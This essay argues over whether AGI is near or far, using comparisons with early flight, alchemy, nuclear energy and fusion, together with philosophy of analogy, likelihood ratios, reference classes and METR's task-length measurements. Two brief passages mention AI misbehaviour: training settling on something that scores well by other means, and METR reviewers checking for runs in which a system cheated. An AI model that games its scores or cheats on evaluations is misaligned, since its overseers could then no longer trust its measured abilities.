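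The wing and propeller problems show that a theory is worth having when trials are expensive. The Wright brothers could search among small steel wings without knowing why one was better, because the wings were cheap to make and test. Full-sized propellers were expensive, so the brothers replaced trials with reasoning.

The motor was the easiest part for the Wright brothers. They asked manufacturers for one that gave eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds, but found nothing suitable. They designed their own and had it running on a test stand six weeks after they began. It settled at 12 horsepower, and they used the surplus to carry a stronger, heavier frame. On 17 December 1903 their machine made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground. Their later machines sometimes rolled over in a turn, a problem they didn't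 solve until September 1905.

Other people explained lift. The central idea is to treat the air around a wing as a straight stream with a circular motion added to it, which makes the air above the wing move faster than the air below. For each metre of wing, the lift is then

L = ρ × V × Γ,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, and Γ the strength of the circular motion, or circulation. Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of this kind in the 1890s, but British mathematicians looked down on him because he had gone to a technical school, according to the magazine Flying. His book did not appear until 1907, the date in Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation*. Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked out the mathematics separately, in papers of 1902 and 1906. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl presented his theory of the boundary layer,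 the thin layer of air beside a surface in which friction matters, at a congress in Heidelberg that the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes. It eventually explained why a wing stalls.

Parts of the theory therefore existed before the first flight, and the Wrights used none of them. But they did more than tinker. Langley's motor was much more powerful for its weight, yet his machine fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

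### The case that AI has no working method

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that AI researchers are in the alchemists' position. Several well-known analogies express this view, but they differ in how the present method is supposed to fail.

Dreyfus's analogy is the oldest. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the Moon. A man at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance and can climb no higher. Dreyfus thought the climber would do better to come down and discover fire. The analogy describes a method with a limit, but it isn't evidence that a particular method has one. Dreyfus had separate evidence in 1965, because the programs he studied had stopped improving. Anyone who uses the analogy now has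 to show that today's systems have stalled too.

Brooks gives present methods more credit. In his analogy, AI researchers spent decades on the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders before deep learning provided the engine for powered flight. He expects AI to change the world as aircraft did, but he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes rockets, and rockets work on different principles. Nobody knows how hard AI's equivalent of rockets will be to build. Brooks notes that if the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not reach orbit.

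The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in the year of the Wrights' first flight, shows how quickly leaving a planet gets harder as the planet gets larger. To gain a speed v, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u must start e^(v/u) times as heavy as it ends. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, and the best chemical exhaust moves at about 4.4, so the ratio is about 13, ignoring air resistance. On an equally dense planet twice as wide, the escape speed doubles and the ratio rises to about 160. At four times the width, it is about 26,000. Without the relevant physics, nobody could have told which planets a rocket could easily leave and which were hopeless, and Brooks thinks AI researchers are equally ignorant about intelligence.

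Brooks's point about ignorance is stronger than his claim that aircraft will never reach the Moon. An aircraft cannot get there because its wings and engines need air, which thins out within a few dozen kilometres. Brooks does not say what deep learning depends on that would run out in the same way. He also admits that he chose the analogy to fit beliefs he already held, so it illustrates his view without adding evidence for it. A reader of his essay objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there is a great deal of useful machinery between today's AI and a human mind. The reader suggested comparing AI with the synthesis of organic molecules, which chemists once thought required a vital force and then gradually mastered.

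The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks researchers are improving the wrong thing. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) repeats his claim that people who hope to create AGI without understanding how it works are like people who expect a skyscraper to fly once it is tall enough. Making a skyscraper taller brings it no closer to flying, whereas an aircraft that climbs higher does get at least a little closer to the Moon.

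Deutsch gave his reasons in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He is sure that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. He argued that nobody can program this ability because nobody knows how it works, and that the field had made no progress in six decades.

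He is less pessimistic about timing than his skyscraper analogy suggests. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the ability must come from the small genetic difference between them. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His opponents can use the same genetic difference to argue for scale, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and perhaps much of the difference in ability comes from size.

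Velthoven and Marcus apply Deutsch's view to recent systems and conclude that AI can only calculate, not formulate new scientific explanations. AI's mathematical work in 2026 makes this hard to maintain in full. When a model proposes a lemma, the proof checker Lean rejects it and the model tries another, the process involves guessing and criticism in something like Popper's sense, although a program supplies the criticism. Deutsch could answer that a proof that no mathematician can follow explains very little.

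Benson-Tilsen argues for a "conceptual" view of AGI without relying on one large analogy. He thinks people will first make AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks), search, probability distributions and universal computation. He thinks such ideas come mostly from a few outstanding thinkers, and often in sequence, so hiring more people speeds up their discovery only slightly. He makes clear that this view alone does not imply that any ideas are still missing. He believes some are, but is less confident about that.

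He mainly argues against the idea that the old obstacles have gone and AGI could now arrive at any time. "Bridges don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight", he writes, since somebody has to design them. He responds similarly to people who say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess that way, but he thinks the self-play of children, or of evolution, has far more structure, and that having one example of an idea doesn't mean having its most powerful form.

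Others take it as a bad sign that the leading researchers cannot describe the design. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* criticises an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose current company says on its website that superintelligence is within reach. The interviewer asked what would let a machine learn the way a teenager learns to drive. Sutskever replied that the teenager has a general sense of how well things are going, which describes the teenager more than the machine. The complaint would be damaging if researchers needed a design before they could build AGI, but the optimists' best reply is that they may not need one.

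### The case that it has one

Kokotajlo compared AI with flight in a 2021 post, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He wrote a dialogue between a person with short timelines and people with long ones, and presented two versions side by side, one about flying machines in the late nineteenth century and one about AI. A condensed version of both follows.

| | Flying machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it is possible | Birds | Human brains |
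| Features to copy | Wings that push on air | Large neural networks |
| Key variables | Power and weight of the motor | Size of the network and length of training |
| Milestone | A motor as powerful for its weight as bird muscle | A network the size of a brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime |
| Sceptics' objection | Nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance | Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data |
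| Optimist's forecast | A few years of details after the milestone | A few years of details after the milestone |

The optimist was right about flight. Kokotajlo found that the Wrights flew at about the time motors matched bird muscle in power for their weight. The brothers' figures, 12 horsepower from a motor designed to weigh at most 200 pounds, come to about 100 watts per kilogram.

Kokotajlo argues that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build, because evolution produces complicated and mysterious designs even when a simple one would work. In his view, a sceptic who points to some feature of the brain has to show both that AGI needs it and that it will not appear soon after the key variables are in place. He calls everything besides those variables that might be necessary "special sauce", and he leaves open that AI might need a lot of it.

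Kokotajlo also says that engineers solved the problem of control only after motors were good enough, and then quickly. The Wrights' account does not fully support this. They had solved most of the problem on gliders by the end of 1902, before they had a motor. Langley had ample power and failed. Flight therefore needed significant ideas, as Benson-Tilsen would expect, and power did not make up for their absence. But two careful people found those ideas within about four years, in their spare time, and needed only cheap experiments to find most of them.

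A reader of the post asked why AI should resemble flight more than, say, microscopic robots that copy themselves. A stronger motor will get a badly designed aircraft off the ground. Being able to place every atom exactly would help people build such robots, but would not give them a working design. Kokotajlo agreed that flight is a single case and weak evidence. His main reason for thinking that computing can make up for missing ideas is that an AI system can be tested on the computer it runs on, so more computing allows more trials.

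Training is a search of this kind. Engineers choose a network, some data and a measure of error. A program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error, and moves them all a small step in that direction. In symbols, it replaces the parameters θ with

θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the error, ∇L shows how the error changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this a great many times. Nobody chose the value of any of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters or had to know what it was for. The Wrights compared fewer than 200 wings and selected the best by hand.

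This answers the demand for a blueprint but leaves open whether the search can succeed. No search among chemical reactions would have found one that makes gold, because none exists. Optimists point out that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, so some settings should make it do whatever a person does. But training may not find those settings, because it moves only in directions that reduce the measured error and may settle on something that scores well by other means.

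Kokotajlo's best example of success without understanding is animal breeding, since breeders got bigger cattle without knowing anything about genes. TsviBT accepts the example but denies that it applies to AI. Breeders select among animals that evolution has already made to work, he says, while AI engineers start from random circuits. If they were selecting among copies of human brains, he would expect AGI much sooner.

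The reply was stronger for the first neural networks than for today's models. Companies now train a model first on a huge amount of human writing, and then reward it for solving problems. In the second stage they select among behaviours that already work fairly well, which is closer to breeding. Benson-Tilsen himself says that an LLM's concepts are mostly "in the data", and people put them there. Text is still a poorer starting point than a brain, because it records what people concluded more fully than how they thought.

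At the extreme, a computer could repeat evolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would take about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 10¹⁷ times more than was feasible when Kokotajlo discussed it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that even this would avoid the need for ideas. He expects most attempts at artificial evolution to soon stop producing anything interesting, often because of the shortcuts that made them feasible.

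### What would tell the two positions apart

If AGI means the ability to do people's intellectual work, AI companies are closer to Newcomen than to the alchemists. A system that writes working software or proves a theorem has done some of that work, as a weak engine does some pumping. Benson-Tilsen instead defines AGI in terms of figuring out how to figure things out. Under that definition, the same results could be like the alchemists' coloured solutions, which brought them no closer to making gold. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define AGI, which no experiment will settle.

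The rest is open to evidence. Both sides expect AI to go on improving at tasks that companies can score automatically. Their predictions should differ for tasks that take a long time, have no clear score and offer few examples to imitate. Benson-Tilsen considers success at such tasks the best sign of real understanding. If present methods lead to AGI, larger models should get better at these too, without special training for each. The rerun of TASTE, in which newer models judged research proposals no better than older ones, is slight evidence for the sceptics. A steady rise in scores over several generations of models, on tests that companies had not trained for, would be much stronger evidence against them.

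Another test is whether a model can learn from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. Kokotajlo thinks more computing can make up for this difference, but it cannot do so directly in a subject too new to have much written about it. Researchers could give a model the same few papers and the same months of practice as a graduate student in such a subject, and see whether it becomes as competent. Benson-Tilsen's account of LLMs, in which their concepts do not grow to fit new contexts, implies the model would be much less competent than the student.

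Sceptics could also say in advance where they expect progress to stop. Brooks's analogy is compatible with any amount of progress short of AGI, because an aircraft can climb higher every year without reaching the Moon. Optimists should likewise say how long a stall would have to last, and on which tasks, before they would conclude that an idea was missing.

The source of each advance is also evidence. Progress through size alone would favour Kokotajlo's key variables, while decades of waiting for each new concept would favour Benson-Tilsen. Written reasoning fits neither pattern well. Larger models alone had not provided it, so it counts as an idea, but researchers found it without a theory of intelligence, and most of the leading companies had a reasoning model within about a year of the first.

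## How much a past case can show, and how the cases are chosen

A sceptic about AGI can point to the attempts to make gold, in which skilled people were centuries from a goal that some thought they had nearly reached. An optimist can point to flight, which arrived before anyone had a full theory of lift. Both happened, so the dispute is about which one AI resembles in the respects that matter. Premise 4 of the pre-chemistry argument, that chemistry is a fair guide to other fields, depends on AI resembling the gold case.

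### When an analogy supports its conclusion

Counting the features two cases share is a poor test of an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans is similar to "has the same length as" among lines because, for both, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

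Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better test in 1966. She sorted the features of the two cases using terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that both cases are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that the new case may or may not have, and the argument's conclusion always comes from this group.

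| | Would-be gold-makers in 1750 | AI researchers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Had useful recipes they could not fully explain | Have useful methods they cannot fully explain |
| Negative analogy | Had never made any gold | Have systems that do some intellectual work |
| Neutral analogy | Had methods that could never have succeeded | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy (the conclusion) | Were 190 years from their goal | Unknown, but the sceptic infers that AGI is far off |

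Hesse required that the two cases share some observable features, that these features be causally connected in the familiar case to the feature in the conclusion, and that the cases have no essential difference. The pre-chemistry argument easily meets the first requirement but fails the second. Chemists lacked a theory and were far from making gold, but even a perfect theory of chemical reactions would have brought them little closer. The argument probably fails the third as well, since a field that has partly reached its goal differs from one that has made no progress towards it.

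Hesse's requirements may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attract the fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. But he had seen all thirteen properties together many times in the laboratory. A sceptic who argues from chemistry alone has only one example of a missing theory and a distant goal occurring together.

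In Paul Bartha's more recent account, an argument by analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the conclusion in the familiar case, and there must be no strong reason to think the connection breaks down in the new one. For gold, the connection is that chemical reactions supply a few electronvolts per atom, while turning another element into gold takes millions. For the analogy to extend to AI, there would have to be a comparable gap between what training can supply and what AGI requires, and nobody has identified one. The connection is more direct for predicting undiscovered elements, which chemists could not do without a better theory. But prediction is one of the things theories are for, and people can sometimes build a thing without being able to predict much about it.

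John Norton takes the most radical view in *The Material Theory of Induction*, arguing that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones and that each must be justified by a fact about its own subject. In one of his examples, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon grow and join the bright part, as mountain tops do at sunrise. He concluded that the Moon has mountains and calculated that the highest rise about four miles. Norton points out that the Earth was only a convenient comparison, and that Galileo could have used a head turning in lantern light. Galileo's conclusion depended on the fact that the dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Resemblance to the Earth would also suggest, wrongly, that the Moon's dark plains are seas.

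Some bad analogies were persuasive for decades. Because heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, physicists believed that the total amount of heat never changes. Norton doubts that a warning about weak analogies would have helped them, because theirs looked strong until James Joule and others showed that heat and work can be converted into each other.

On Norton's view, a sceptic would have to establish some fact about AI, for example that no amount of training on text and graded tasks can produce an ability AGI requires. A sceptic who could show this would no longer need the comparison with chemistry. Kokotajlo's comparison with flight has the same problem, because it depends on whether computing power does for AI what engine power did for aircraft.

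People usually turn to analogies when they lack such facts. Norton allows them to guess the fact and then test it, as engineers do with the Reynolds analogy, according to which a fluid in a pipe loses heat to the walls the same way it loses momentum. This implies that two measurable numbers, the friction factor *f* and the Stanton number St, obey *f*/8 = St. In measurements, the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids. Nobody has stated the analogy between AI and chemistry precisely enough to test it like this.

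The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. The history of gold-making shows that able experimenters can badly misjudge how close they are to success, which is enough reason to investigate whether AI researchers might do the same. Estimating how probable that is requires numbers from more than one field.

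### What a missing theory is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the evidence is that AI lacks a basic theory, and the hypotheses are that AGI is "far" (more than ten years away) or "near" (within ten years).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of fields far from their goal and 60% of fields near their goal lack a theory. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Someone who starts with even odds should then consider AGI 1.5 times as likely to be far as near, which gives a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%, that it is far.

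The result depends heavily on the figure for near fields:

| Near fields that lack a theory | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AGI is far, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% |

A sceptic who is 90% confident on this evidence alone must believe that hardly any field comes within ten years of its goal without a theory. Seven of the ten achievements dated in the previous section's table had no such theory ten years beforehand. Even the fission bomb is one of them, because Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission only six years before it. The list deliberately included cases of both kinds, so 70% is not an estimate for fields in general, but the seven cases make a figure as low as 10% hard to believe.

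The starting odds matter at least as much. Counting from 1750, the search for gold was more than ten years from success for 180 years, and within ten years of it for only ten. Someone who knew only that AI was at a random point in a search of that length would start with about a 95% chance that AGI is more than ten years away, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise this to nearly 97%. Most of that confidence comes from assuming that the search for AGI is as long as the search for gold, which is the point in dispute.

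Other evidence can easily outweigh a ratio of 1.5. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of near fields can already achieve a weaker version of their goal, but only 40% of far fields can. AI can do a weaker version of intellectual work, so this evidence has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Starting from even odds, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or about a 43% chance that AGI is far. This multiplication is valid only if, among far fields and among near ones, having a weak version is unrelated to having a theory. A sceptic likewise can't count "AI has no theory" and "nobody can say how to build AGI" as separate evidence, because they are largely the same fact.

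### Why goals seem far away until late

People also judge how long a goal will take to reach by how remote it seems to those working on it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this impression is nearly useless. An expert who says something is fifty years off often means only that they don't see how to do it, and that may be true whether it is fifty years away or two.

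Suppose 95% of experts judge a goal remote when it is far off, and 80% still do when it is near. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so one expert's judgment that the goal is remote raises the probability that it is far off from 50% to 54%. These figures are also only illustrative.

Yudkowsky adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, so everyone else's sense of how hard it is is even less informative. He compares waiting for experts to agree that AGI is close with waiting for a fire alarm that will never ring. His historical evidence is what Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford said shortly before flight and nuclear energy arrived. He describes these cases briefly, from secondary accounts, and the original sources support him less neatly than his summary suggests.

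### What experts said before flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected astronomers in the United States, was the best-known pessimist about flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area to support it. He concluded that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

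Newcomb's calculation was correct, but it applied only to machines of the same design. He acknowledged this in a longer essay, which he published in a magazine on 22 October 1903 and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He credited Alexander Graham Bell with pointing out that changing the design could get round the problem.

The essay also draws a historical analogy, in which Newcomb suggested that flight might be a problem like squaring the circle. Mathematicians had tried since antiquity to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and had finally proved it impossible with the methods they allowed themselves. As an "almost universal rule", Newcomb wrote, people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only by discovering some agency those predecessors had never conceived of. He therefore thought flight required "a great discovery, not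 a great invention". He was claiming that an idea was missing, and he supported the claim much as sceptics about AGI do today.

Newcomb ruled out only a practical machine for long flights made from known materials and driven by known forces. Today in Science History quotes his 1903 article, in which he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds. The Wrights' flights in December 1903 covered less than 300 metres and did not refute him. Their 24-mile flight in October 1905 did, but he still reprinted the essay the following year. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news, his authority was one reason people dismissed reports that the Wrights had flown.

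The New York Times published its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's machine fell into the Potomac and 69 days before the Wrights flew. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one million to ten million years. Both figures are the bird's time multiplied by a thousand, and the editorial gave no reason for that number.

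The passage is plainly a joke, from an article that describes Langley's machine going "plunk" into the river. The writer was right about that machine, which failed again in December. But the writer was also making a serious argument that engineers could not do quickly, with worse materials, what had taken nature so long. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so they can choose what to vary and copy what works.

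Wilbur Wright's case is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because nobody knew more about the problem than he did. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur recalled telling his brother in 1901, after a disappointing season with their second glider, that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. But he was recalling the remark seven years later, and other accounts give different figures, including a thousand years. The remark also came at a low moment, since the brothers were building their wind tunnel within a few months.

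Wilbur said in the same speech that he had avoided all predictions since then, which was not quite true. In a letter of January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that three of his rivals had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. The rivals were much too hopeful, but Wilbur's forecast was also wrong, because Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel eighteen months after the letter. Blériot had watched Wilbur fly in the meantime, so it is debatable how independent his solution was.

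### What experts said before nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine", as The Times reported the next morning. He meant bombarding atoms with particles such as protons, nearly all of which miss their targets, and he was right that this is a hopeless way to produce power. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938.

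The report annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who read it in London. By his own account, he saw a way round the difficulty while crossing a street soon afterwards. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

Szilard did not know which element would work. He spent years on the wrong ones, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin finished the paper showing that neutrons split uranium. When Szilard heard the news, he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter. He had the key idea five years early but lost hope within days of the discovery that made it work. This supports Yudkowsky more strongly than Rutherford's remark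 does.

Yudkowsky also says that in 1939, three years before he built the first reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. This figure seems to come from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single success does not show that Fermi judged badly. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away if it was possible at all, but he admits that he lost the source.

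A sceptic can also cite the history of nuclear energy. In 1933 a necessary discovery was still missing, and engineering could not have replaced it. The discovery came five years later, and a working reactor four years after that.

### Goals that experts thought were close

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the Sun, and physicists had already used it in hydrogen bombs. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public.

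In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell, said he was 90% certain that its ZETA machine was producing neutrons from fusion. Further measurements showed that nearly all the neutrons had another cause, and the laboratory withdrew the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy from a fusion target (about 3.15 megajoules) than its lasers delivered to it (2.05 megajoules), although the lasers had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid.

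Fusion is hard for both sides to explain. Physicists understood the basic reactions by the end of the 1930s, so the lack of a fundamental theory cannot explain the delay, although they underestimated how turbulent a hot gas becomes in a magnetic field. But fusion researchers were decades late even though they also had everything that made Thomas Newcomen's position hopeful. Their machines produced some fusion, they could measure how much, and a standard measure of performance rose about ten-thousandfold in roughly thirty years.

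Money was part of the reason. An American government plan of 1976 gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, ranging from around 1990 with the largest budget to perhaps never with the smallest. Actual spending soon fell below the smallest budget. A forecast that depends on a budget has not failed if nobody provides the money, but Bhabha's forecast had no such condition.

People have also repeatedly announced that an HIV vaccine was close. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. In 1997 President Bill Clinton set a ten-year target for developing one. There is still no licensed HIV vaccine. Researchers had identified the virus and knew in general how vaccines work, but HIV mutates too fast for the antibodies that most candidate vaccines produce.

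### Which forecasts people remember

Heckler's forecast shows how such stories change in the retelling. She predicted that tests of a vaccine would begin within two years, which was about a year too early, since the first American trial in people began in 1987. People often say that she promised the vaccine itself within two years.

Wrong forecasts make good stories, whether they dismissed something that was later built or promised something that still doesn't exist. By 1911, Newcomb was already a cautionary example in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*. More than a century later, the headline of IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* presents the editorial's joke as a forecast. Correct forecasts rarely make good stories, and few people remember that the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan,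 finished two years early.

Pessimistic predictions that prove correct are even easier to overlook. Newcomb recalled in his 1901 article that Congress had once paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain with explosives, and that enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The scientists were right, but they don't appear in lists of expert predictions.

In another example from Yudkowsky's essay, he asked a panel of AI experts at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named the Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50–60%, and the expert expected them to stay below 80%. A few months later, a result of about 70% made the forecast look doubtful. But the best systems were still near 70% in early 2019 and reached about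 90% only later that year, so the forecast seems to have narrowly held.

Collecting famous errors can greatly distort our impression of experts. Suppose 1,000 experts each say some goal is far off, and 950 are right. The collection would draw only on the other 50, and a reader might conclude that experts are always wrong about such things. The same applies to optimists, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, whose AI forecasts are famous because they failed.

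Famous errors can still show that a kind of error is possible. Wilbur Wright's remark shows that the leading person in a field can think success is decades away two years before achieving it. Fusion shows that leading people can expect success within twenty years and be wrong by at least fifty years. Neither case shows how often such errors happen, which we need to know to estimate the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, noting that people were also saying "fifty years" when flight really was that far away.

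### Choosing a reference class

To find out how often such things happen, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster taking the "inside view" predicts from the details of a problem, while one taking the "outside view" ignores most of the details and looks at what happened in similar cases.

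The outside view works well for everyday tasks. In 2002 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked one group of people to describe in detail when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Planning in detail made the forecasts worse, and asking what had happened in previous years would probably have made them better. AGI forecasters have no such record to consult, because nobody has seen an AGI arrive.

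Even with plenty of data, one case can belong to several classes that point to different conclusions, which is known as the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen become ill from living in Madeira, but that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis get better there. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so it is unclear whether he should go. He could look at other Englishmen with tuberculosis, but there may be very few of them. Each added detail makes the class more relevant but smaller, until it contains only the case in question.

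AI belongs both to the class of fields without a basic theory, which seems to favour the sceptic, and to the class of technologies with a weak version that engineers can improve by trial, which seems to favour the optimist. One could also compare it with goals people have pursued since antiquity, or with things nature had already produced. Flight and gold, the cases the two sides started with, belong to both of the last two classes.

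Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people use "outside view" for almost anything that isn't a detailed model. His list includes trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve an actual reference class, and he thinks the other methods are trusted because of a reputation that only reference classes have earned.

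Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead. He describes an analogy as being like a reference class with lower standards, because it allows fewer cases and looser similarities. By this definition, the pre-chemistry argument is an analogy, and so is his own comparison with flight, which he accepted was weak evidence.

One reviewer of the post thought this went too far, because people misuse many good words and banning one is useful mainly as a temporary exercise to make them say what they mean. Another reader defended a looser distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, but agreed that calling something an outside view can make it sound stronger than it is. Kokotajlo accepted that the milder advice was sensible but stood by his version. His stricter practice seems better for forecasts of AGI, because a reader can't judge a claim that AGI is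 far off "on the outside view" without knowing which cases the speaker has counted.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would have to start from goals that people wrote down before anyone knew how they would turn out. In the 1660s, for example, Robert Boyle listed about two dozen things he hoped science would achieve, including flight, the transmutation of metals, a reliable way to find longitude at sea, longer life, and glass that bends without breaking. Sailors could find longitude reliably about a century later, but powered flight took some 240 years and artificial gold about 275. For several of the others, it is hard to say whether anyone has succeeded. Boyle's list includes both gold and flight, and he did not choose them to make a point about AI, but the list is too short and too personal to settle much.

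For each decade, say, of a field's history, the researcher would then have to record whether the field had a theory, whether it had achieved a weak version of its goal, and how many people were working on it. Ideally, the people recording this would not know when the field reached its goal, because hindsight makes an early theory look better or worse than it did at the time. That would be hard to arrange for an invention as famous as the aeroplane.

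The sample has to include unfinished goals, such as fusion power and an HIV vaccine, because a list of achievements alone makes progress look faster than it was. Suppose people began pursuing five goals in the same year, reached three of them after 10, 20 and 30 years, and are still working on the other two after 70. The average wait for the three finished goals is 20 years. For all five, it is at least 40, and it rises every year that the last two remain unfinished.

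The number of cases matters too. Suppose a researcher found 50 independent fields that were within ten years of their goal, and 30 of them lacked a theory. The estimate would be 60%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If 90% of fields far from their goal lack a theory, the likelihood ratio would be between about 1.2 and 2, and even odds that AGI is far would rise to a probability between 55% and 66%.

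## Forecasts that extend measured trends in AI capability

Trend forecasters extend AI's own record of improvement instead of using a reference class. They don't need a theory of intelligence, only a measure that still works when systems become much better. Scores on most tests can't exceed 100%, but the length of the tasks a system can complete has no such limit. The best-known forecasts extend the trend in task length.

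### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average but no prior familiarity with the task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

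An AI system then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. A standard way to write such a curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β),

where P is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The horizon at 80% success is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of H, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

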